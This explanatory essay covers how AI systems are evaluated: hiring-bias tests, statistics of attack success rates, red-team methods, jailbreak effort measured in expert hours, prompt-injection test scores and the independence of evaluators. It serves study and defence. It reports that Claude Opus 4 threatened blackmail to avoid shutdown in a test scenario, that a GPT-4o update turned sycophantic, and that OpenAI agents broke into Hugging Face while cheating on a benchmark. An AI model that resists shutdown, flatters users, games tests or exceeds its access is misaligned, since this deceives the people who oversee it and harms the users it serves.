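Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the second kind of advertisement as penalising non-white candidates, whose scores did fall the most. But white candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds, although the gap between Black and white candidates almost disappeared with the second. Whether the gender results look like bias against women or in their favour also depends largely on which scores are compared. Women scored 6.72 for jobs with competitive wording and 7.53 for jobs with cooperative wording, which the researchers call a penalty for women. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, so women were 0.13 points behind men with competitive wording and 0.42 ahead with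 cooperative wording.

Averages over a whole group can hide opposite effects within it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a test by An and colleagues with more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Pooling the two groups would at least partly cancel out these effects. Karvonen and Marks put the effects in that test at only 1 to 2%.

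All of these researchers varied the candidate's race or gender and kept the qualifications the same. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, instead used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. They work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, and compared its product with general-purpose models. They counted a candidate as selected if the model gave a score at or above its median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 71.7% of Hispanic, 68.5% of white, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American candidates. With Llama 4 Maverick, Hispanic candidates were about 10 points behind white candidates, rather than 3 points ahead as with GPT-4o.

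GPT-4o therefore favoured Black candidates slightly in one study and white candidates slightly in the other, but the results don't contradict each other. Karvonen and Marks measured how a model reacts to a name. In the Eightfold study, the model never saw a name, so any difference must come from the rest of the résumé. The groups may have had different experience, or the model may have marked candidates down for things irrelevant to the job but more common in one group. Selection rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

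American regulators nevertheless look at selection rates first. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group. GPT-4o's rate for Native American candidates was 77% of its rate for Asian candidates. For Eightfold's own product, the lowest ratio between racial groups was 96%. Eightfold has a commercial interest in that comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

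These hiring studies all tested models from 2025 or earlier, several of them much older. The results are therefore better evidence of how a fairness test can mislead than of how the latest models treat applicants.

### How many cases a fairness test needs

Small gaps matter when a system handles many people. If an employer considers a million applicants from each of two groups, a gap of 2 percentage points means 20,000 fewer interviews for one of them. But detecting a gap that small takes a large test. If the two groups consist of different people, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

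$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true selection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. When both rates are near 50%, the formula gives:

| True gap | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 9,800 |
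| 6 percentage points | about 1,090 |
| 12 percentage points | about 270 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A test with 270 people per group would probably detect a gap as large as the worst one in Karvonen and Marks's study, but would usually miss a gap of 2 points. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little without the range of gaps consistent with the data. That range was wide in the ChatGPT Health study.

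Using each résumé twice, with only the name changed, makes the test much more efficient. Most of the variation between candidates cancels out, and only the résumés with different decisions for the two names affect the result. Suppose that the decision changes for 10% of résumés, with 6% favouring one group and 4% the other. The gap is again 2 points, and the number of résumés needed is

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.10 - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

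That is about 3,900 decisions instead of 19,600. For a gap of 12 points, where decisions favour one group on 14% of résumés and the other on 2%, about 80 résumés are enough, which is why Karvonen and Marks could find large gaps with about 110. Their error bars may still be too narrow, because they treat the results under the four anti-bias instructions as independent even though all four were tested on the same résumés.

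Testers can't pair real applicants in this way, and the groups they most want to check are often the smallest. Even with about 10,000 records, Anzenberg and colleagues could only place GPT-4o's lowest ratio between racial groups somewhere from 0.70 to 0.85, so it may or may not breach the four-fifths rule. Dividing candidates by both race and gender gave them 14 groups. Detecting a 2-percentage-point gap between any two of them would take about 137,000 applicants if the groups were equal in size and had selection rates near 50%.

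Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Fourteen groups form 91 pairs, so at the 5% level a tester should expect four or five "significant" gaps even if the system treats everyone equally. Dividing the lowest selection rate by the highest has a similar problem, because chance alone will make some groups' rates higher than others, especially when the groups are small. A tester can limit false alarms by choosing the most important comparisons in advance or by checking a suspicious gap against new data.

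### Stereotypes that English-language tests miss

More data won't help if a test leaves out the stereotypes that matter to the system's users. Most bias tests concern groups and prejudices in North America and Western Europe. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise on bias in Asia. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries, and more than 300 people took part in a later online round. Participants tested four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which is designed for Southeast Asian languages.

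The experts first agreed on the most important kinds of bias in their own countries, drawing on BBQ's categories and their own experience. The Indian experts, for example, gave priority to caste, and the South Korean experts to physical appearance. Each participant then played an ordinary user who wasn't trying to trick the model, once in English and once in a regional language. Questions with a positive slant were particularly effective at revealing bias. The models gave biased answers when participants asked which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people. A benchmark made up of insults and negative stereotypes would not detect this kind of bias.

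During the event in Singapore, participants submitted 2,209 responses that they considered biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86% of the accepted cases, the biased answer came after a single message. Gender was the largest category, with 26% of the cases. Geography and national identity accounted for almost 23%, and socio-economic status for 19%.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases and English for 30.6%. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) presents this as a finding that safeguards were weaker in regional languages. That may be true, but the percentages cover only successful attempts, so they don't show how often attempts succeeded. They correspond to about 926 cases in regional languages and 409 in English. If participants had made 3,000 attempts in regional languages and 1,000 in English, the models would have failed 31% of the time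 in regional languages and 41% in English. IMDA calls the results indicative and notes that participants' language skills influenced them. To compare the languages, the organisers would need to count unsuccessful attempts too and have equally fluent people try the same prompts in each language.

The exercise is more convincing as a way to find kinds of bias that other tests leave out. Even the English half found some, because participants asked about local names, places and customs. Translating a Western benchmark into Thai or Hindi would not add those subjects. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that public exercises like this one let governments draw on the knowledge of a whole country or region and help small companies that could not afford such tests themselves.

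The method takes a lot of work, because people have to write the prompts and judge the answers. IMDA plans to turn the results into benchmarks that developers can run automatically. Developers could then check new models for the stereotypes already found with little effort, but other communities would still need their own experts. The Singapore event covered India only in English and Hindi, and IMDA reports that the Indian government's AI programme is considering a similar exercise in more Indian languages.

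## Testing against people who try to make the system fail

Participants in Singapore's exercise played ordinary users who weren't trying to trick the model. Someone who wants a harmful answer will reword a refused request, watch what the system does and try again, and may need to succeed only once. Such an attacker is looking for the system's worst case, whereas random testing estimates how often it fails on average.

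Suppose a system refuses a dangerous request in all but one of a million possible wordings. A tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding the exception, so the test will probably show no failures. The 3/n bound on the failure rate calculated from that result holds for people who choose their wording at random, which attackers don't. If each response let an attacker rule out half of the remaining wordings, about 20 attempts would be enough, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Real responses seldom give such clear hints, but any hint reduces the number of attempts needed.

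OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, reports both an average failure rate and the results of deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI replayed past conversations and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from the largest model, Sol, would break its harassment policy. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The two results concern different harms, so they can't be compared directly, but sampling ordinary conversations would have been very unlikely to reveal what AISI found.

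### The steps of a red-team exercise

An exercise starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what skill and access, and for what purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears con artists. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

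The threat model also determines what counts as a failure. False legal advice is a serious failure if testers are worried about ordinary users who might rely on it in court, but it hardly matters if they are worried about a thief trying to get company data from an email assistant.

In its cybersecurity threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave priority to three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI expects that a model would have to help over dozens or hundreds of exchanges to make a real difference to such an operation. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works on many requests without changes. If attackers needed a new jailbreak at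 every step, the operation would become slow and expensive. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that take only one answer, such as dangerous advice to a person in crisis.

Next, the organisers decide what the testers can see and how long they have. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had labelled each message. AISI also had the exact wording of the policy. Real attackers have none of this, so the test was stricter than one with ordinary access. But real attackers can outnumber testers. Ten people working full-time for a month put in about 1,600 hours, while 10,000 users spending an hour each on a new model put in 10,000.

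The testers then search for attacks by hand or with programs. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip.

Testers judge an attack by whether it gets past the safeguards and whether the model still works properly afterwards. OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden output on several examples, then tried the promising ones on longer tasks, including those in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best attack from the automated search and 83.6% without the attack, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With blocking switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks.

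The last steps are to repair the system and retest it. After OpenAI added further safeguards, the success rate of that attack fell to 0%, but the underlying weakness may remain, because a developer can block a known attack without removing the weakness behind it. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. A retest should also include harmless requests, because safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, as OpenAI acknowledges its stricter cybersecurity safeguards can.

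### What an attack success rate counts

Testers often summarise an exercise with an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the grader counts as successes. A goal is the harmful thing an attacker wants, such as help with building a phishing website. An attempt is one try at getting it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

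$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that system A fails on 2% of attempts and system B on 5%:

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

A developer who tested A with 100 attempts per goal would publish an attack success rate of 87%, and one who tested B with one attempt per goal would publish 5%. A reader would conclude that B is far safer, although A is safer whenever both are tested with the same number of attempts.

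Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one against the same Llama 2 model. For each goal, the new method generated 392 responses and picked the most promising, whereas the established method produced only one. With 392 independent attempts, a 0.6% chance of success per attempt is enough to reach 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to judging one drug by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

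The established method also used considerable computation, running 500 steps before its single response. The researchers suggest that a fairer test would have given it 392 attempts too, using the intermediate results of those steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much better sophisticated attacks work than simply repeating a plain request. A large evaluation had tested 17 attack methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal. On one Llama 2 model, the best method had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each plain request 50 times, with settings that made its answers more varied, the success rate was 83%. They used a different grader, so the five-point gap means little, but a new attack method should at least beat repetition.

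The formula assumes that every goal has the same chance of success, which can make a large difference. Imagine two systems that each fail on 20% of single attempts. The first has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, while the second always fails on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. After 49 attempts per goal, an attacker would succeed on more than 99.9% of goals against the first system but only 20% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the model's settings. The single-attempt success rate usually stayed at about 20%, but the rate over 49 attempts rose when more goals had at least a small chance of success.

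The ranking of A and B can therefore reverse as the attacker makes more attempts. If B's failures all came from the same 5% of goals, its rate would stay at 5% however many times the attacker tried. If A's failures were spread evenly across goals, repeated attempts would succeed on many more of them. Developers can avoid misleading comparisons by publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts, along with the results for each goal.

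Attack success rates can be impossible to compare when tests use different goals, even if the number of attempts is the same. The evaluation of 17 methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded on the first try with no attack. Some were for things that no usage policy would reasonably forbid, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a quarter of the goals in a test are harmless, a system that answers only those has an attack success rate of 25% and looks less safe than a system that refuses everything and scores 0%.

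Graders can also make equally safe systems score differently. In an example from the same paper, a grader is right 80% of the time on each of two equally safe systems, but they score 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Repeated attempts magnify grading errors. A grader that wrongly reports a success in 1% of attempts will report at least one success for 63% of goals after 100 attempts at each, even if no attack worked.

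A single document can contain several rates that aren't directly comparable. In the GPT-5.6 card, the CyberGym figure is the share of tasks completed. For an automated attacker called GPT-Red, OpenAI reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded. A third test, of the model without its outer safeguards, measures how often it resists attack in the worst case, for attackers with different budgets.

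### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing systems, because every system faces the same inputs and a program can easily rerun them after each change. But developers can train their systems to resist those particular attacks, and real attackers can use others. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and noted that tools with a fixed set of prompts may miss failures that appear only over several messages or when the attacker adapts. Someone also has to add new attacks, and many existing tools have no active developer.

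OpenAI's results on prompt injection show how quickly a fixed set of test attacks can become too easy. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. Scores for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, rose from 65% for GPT-5.1 to 97% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also made stronger versions of these attacks for web search and other tools. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on the original set and 69.7% on the stronger one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% and 91.0%. The two sets involve different tools, so not all of the difference comes from the strength of the attacks. Still, a developer with only the first set could have concluded that GPT-5.4 had almost no weakness to prompt injection.

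An adaptive attacker studies a particular system and adjusts the attack based on how the system responds. Adaptive testing has overturned favourable results even for the best-defended systems. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against these systems.

Developers need to retry known jailbreaks to check that earlier repairs still work after a model changes, and also search for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. OpenAI did both before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated searches, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). By OpenAI's own assessment, Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the overview doesn't state how long a skilled attacker needed to break either model.

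### Human and automated red teams

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend using automation to test more widely and people to decide what to look for. The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that writes variations of a prompt, carries out attacks over several messages and scores the responses. Testers can also use a program to repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it succeeds.

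People have been better than benchmarks at finding new kinds of failure, because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When newer models seemed more persuasive, Microsoft's team investigated whether someone could combine one with speech software to run automated scams. People also look beyond the model. In a video-processing product, the team found that the weakness was outdated ordinary software, which no set of harmful prompts would have revealed.

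Bullwinkel and colleagues add that simple manual attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Many optimised attacks need a lot of computing power and full access to the model, which people attacking commercial systems rarely have. An automated test built on optimised attacks may therefore cover attacks that are unlikely in practice and miss the simpler ones that real attackers use.

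CSET also doubts that AI systems are creative enough to replace human testers, though this may be changing. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it compete repeatedly against models that defend themselves, and says it discovers new attack strategies. AISI's February 2026 method is also automated. Neither example shows that programs find the same range of failures as people do. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as particularly strong at one kind of attack, prompt injection. Microsoft's lessons come from experience rather than a controlled comparison of human and automated teams.

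Each automated attempt is cheap, but the total cost can be large. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing would cost $1.4 million. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks within hours, although they had inside information and skills that took years to acquire. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that human testers may see a lot of disturbing material and need support and the freedom to stop. Some subjects also require specialists to judge the output.

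Automation replaces people most often in scoring. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used an AI grader, and none had a built-in way for people to score the responses. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. A team can combine human and automated testing so that people find a new type of failure, programs measure how widely it occurs, and people check a sample of the scores.

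### What a failed attack is worth

In December 2024, CSET brought together people from universities, government and companies for a workshop on AI testing. Its summary concludes that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't guarantee that it has none, because the results show only what happened under specific conditions. The participants also acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. The summary warns that people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that it will be safe, although testing alone doesn't make it safer.

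A successful attack is proof because anyone can repeat it. A failed attack might only mean that the attackers lacked skill, time or luck. But it can still be evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to calculate its strength. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the red team would succeed against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change as follows:

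$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose the odds that a system is unsafe are even before the team tests it. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break this system divides those odds by nine, lowering the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones, the probability only falls to 40%. If it would break 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence about whether the system is safe.

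These figures are illustrative, but they show that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe systems, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test good. The calculation also explains the appeal of skilled attackers. If a fixed set of prompts produces harm once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe system and once in 2,000 on a safe one, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence of safety as the single failed attack in the first example provides.

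The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows the true values of $q_1$ and $q_0$. As a partial remedy, the CSET summary suggests including an unguarded version of the model in tests of safeguards. If the testers can't get harmful output even from that version, their failure against the guarded one is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. But an unguarded model is an easy target, so a stricter check would use a system whose safeguards have a known flaw, such as the version before a repair, and testers who haven't heard about the flaw.

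### Measuring effort in expert hours

If a red team breaks every system it tests, its success doesn't show which systems are stronger. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. But some systems took much longer to break than others, so AISI also measured how much effort each one took. Testers may be unable to prove that a system has no weaknesses, as the CSET workshop concluded, but they can measure how hard it is to find one.

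AISI's testers tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

Each of these times comes from one search, so luck plays a large part. A rough model is that an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of work. Under this model, a single result of seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about 2 to 280 hours. The evidence that the systems differ is stronger. If both took equally long on average, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%. However, AISI presented this pair as an example of progress, and a pair chosen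 for its contrast is likely to exaggerate the typical change.

The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else spent finding the public weakness, so part of the difference between the systems is that the first already had a published attack against it. If the new jailbreak for the second system became public and the developer didn't block it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

AISI's result supports only the claim that experts with a certain level of access needed about seven hours to get one system to answer one category of harmful request. AISI found that the same model can be much easier to break outside biology, and that recent systems from different companies vary widely. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.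 In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

AISI measured whether the model complied, and cautions that this doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk of a biological attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop such a jailbreak, but we can't tell from the seven hours how much longer.

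Whether seven hours is a lot depends on the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues say security work aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Seven hours of skilled work might deter a curious teenager, but it is trivial for a group planning to steal billions from a bank. An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak. If it works on 1,000 requests, seven hours comes to about 25 seconds per request. If each request needed its own seven hours of work, the total would be 7,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work.

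Real attackers face some obstacles that authorised testers may not. For example, OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly probe its safeguards, which would slow an attacker down. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are worthwhile even if they only cause delay, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

Measurements of the effort needed to break a system go out of date quickly. A repair can make the system harder to break, while a published jailbreak or a better search program can suddenly make it easier. AISI's automated method appeared only two months after its report, and an estimate in expert hours may no longer apply to an attacker who has such a program. AISI's testers often broke GPT-5.6 within hours, but that finding can't update the earlier figure because it concerned cybersecurity and the testers had inside information.

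A developer who reports expert hours should therefore also give the date, the exact version of the system, the testers' access and the category of harm, and should repeat the measurement after every major change. Such changes are frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so even a careful measurement of GPT-5.6 would have described the company's leading model for only eight weeks.

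## What specialists contribute to a test

AISI's test of biological safeguards measured how long experts took to get an answer, but not whether the answer was correct. Checking the answer takes a biologist, who may not know how to get past a safeguard. A good test draws on three kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as medicine, security or a language. The second is knowledge of the model, especially how to get its best performance. The third is knowledge of measurement, which means knowing how to design a test so that its result supports the conclusion people want to draw.

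### What a test loses without each kind of knowledge

Testers who don't know the subject can write a faulty answer key. Anthropic found that some questions in MMLU, the general knowledge test, had the wrong answer marked as correct or had no answer. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, while a model that memorised the faulty key during training can score 100%. Subject knowledge also determines which harms testers look for, such as the caste bias that Indian experts prioritised in Singapore's exercise.

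Testing for threats to national security may require secret knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessors particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or the expertise. But security clearances can limit what these assessors pass on, so a developer may learn that its model has a dangerous weakness without learning enough to fix it. A successful test can also create a legal problem, because the model may produce legally controlled information. In 2023, Anthropic asked for a legal safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies working with governments and outside testers on such risks.

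In an early audit of Anthropic's systems, the auditors' weak point was their knowledge of the model. The Alignment Research Center looked for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself or become hard to shut down. The auditors knew what they were looking for, but elicitation, which means getting a model to perform near its limits, is itself a research problem, and Anthropic says most of the expertise in it is inside AI companies. If a model fails a task in such an audit, it may lack the ability, or the auditors may not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but it took so much scientific and engineering support that the company had to divert staff from its own tests.

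Researchers who don't know enough about measurement can exaggerate what a real observation shows. In July 2025, AISI criticised tests that look for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, had no hypothesis or control condition, and led to unwarranted conclusions.

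In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had revised the scenario until they got it. If a model emailed the chief executive for help, for example, they could add a line saying that he was on a plane. Headlines nonetheless presented the blackmail as something AI systems do.

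Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defends the method as a way to show people what the risks look like. It does show that a model can blackmail someone, but it shows less about how often a model tends to do so. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a scenario, and the model blackmails someone in 80% of runs of the last version and never in the others. Across all 20 versions, the rate is 4%. A reader also needs to know what the model does with the same emails when nobody plans to shut it down. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The blackmail scenario supports a claim about capability much better than one about propensity.

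### Why an exam in biology doesn't measure help to a novice

Developers have often treated low exam scores as a sign of safety. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described the reasoning that a model that can't pass a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. This argument no longer applied once scores rose. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts who could search the internet.

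A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. An exam gives the model a complete question with a definite answer, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, recognise bad advice, carry out each step by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. In the study by Bean and colleagues, models that did well on written medical cases were much less useful to members of the public, and laboratory work also requires physical skill. An exam might also understate a model's help, because patient explanations of basic techniques could be worth more to a beginner than correct answers to hard questions.

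To measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it, researchers need people to try the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a physical laboratory to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet only. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only a short period.

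The trial is also a good example of measurement expertise. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the most striking outcome afterwards. Independent judges decided who had succeeded.

Only 5.2% of the participants with a model (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only (5 of 76). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices to finish, but with so few successes it could easily have missed an effect. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. A trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the formula for comparing two groups in the section on fairness.

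Results on the individual tasks contain more information, because more people succeed at one task than at the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues combined these results and estimated that a participant with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. They decided to make this estimate after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

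The two results are compatible. If a model multiplies the chance of success at each of a project's three independent tasks by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by 1.4³, or about 2.7, which is just inside the range consistent with the completion rates. A benefit that looks modest for one task could therefore matter a good deal over a whole project, although the completion rates provide no evidence that it did here.

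The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't show whether newer models do, since they may give better advice and people may have become better at using them. Higher exam scores for a newer model don't answer the question either. The trial was necessary because nobody knew how exam scores relate to uplift, and one trial isn't enough to establish that relationship. Researchers would need to repeat it with later models to learn whether uplift rises with exam scores, and each repetition takes far longer than the few days that outside testers often get before a release.

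### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Developers can also have the right experts but give their judgement too little weight. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives its account of why it didn't stop the release.

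The update did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

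OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective remarks justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

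The A/B tests had another weakness: one of their measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had included a new reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes this reward made the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. Someone who understood measurement could have pointed out that the favourable A/B result was partly what the training had aimed for, and so was weak evidence against the testers' doubts.

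Hindsight can give the testers too much credit, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Their unease would then double the odds that an update is bad, raising the probability from 10% to about 18%. That is too low to justify cancelling a release, but it is a strong reason to delay it for a few days, ask the testers for examples, and build a test around them.

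OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try models before release, and to block a release if expert judgement is against it, even when the A/B results are good. The last promise is the hardest to keep, because a company under pressure to release can dismiss an expert's doubts as vague.

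### Time, money and independence

Outside specialists often get little time with a new model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its plans to fit and then got only four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testing periods from under a week to over 20 business days, and notes that limited access and information also make evaluations less rigorous. In four days, testers can run their existing benchmarks but have little chance to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, so a low score is hard to interpret.

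The cost of computing is another obstacle, since few outsiders could afford a search like OpenAI's for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, at an estimated $1.4 million. Evaluators therefore often depend on the companies they examine. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing. It acknowledges that this arrangement and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that bought its own computing would be more independent but could afford fewer tests.

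Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, working inside the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but few organisations can afford that.

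A strict rule against personal ties would exclude many of the people who know the models best. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Disclosing such ties lets readers take any bias into account, though it doesn't remove the bias.

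### Evaluators inside the company

Giving outside evaluators more time before a release wouldn't help with failures that happen earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

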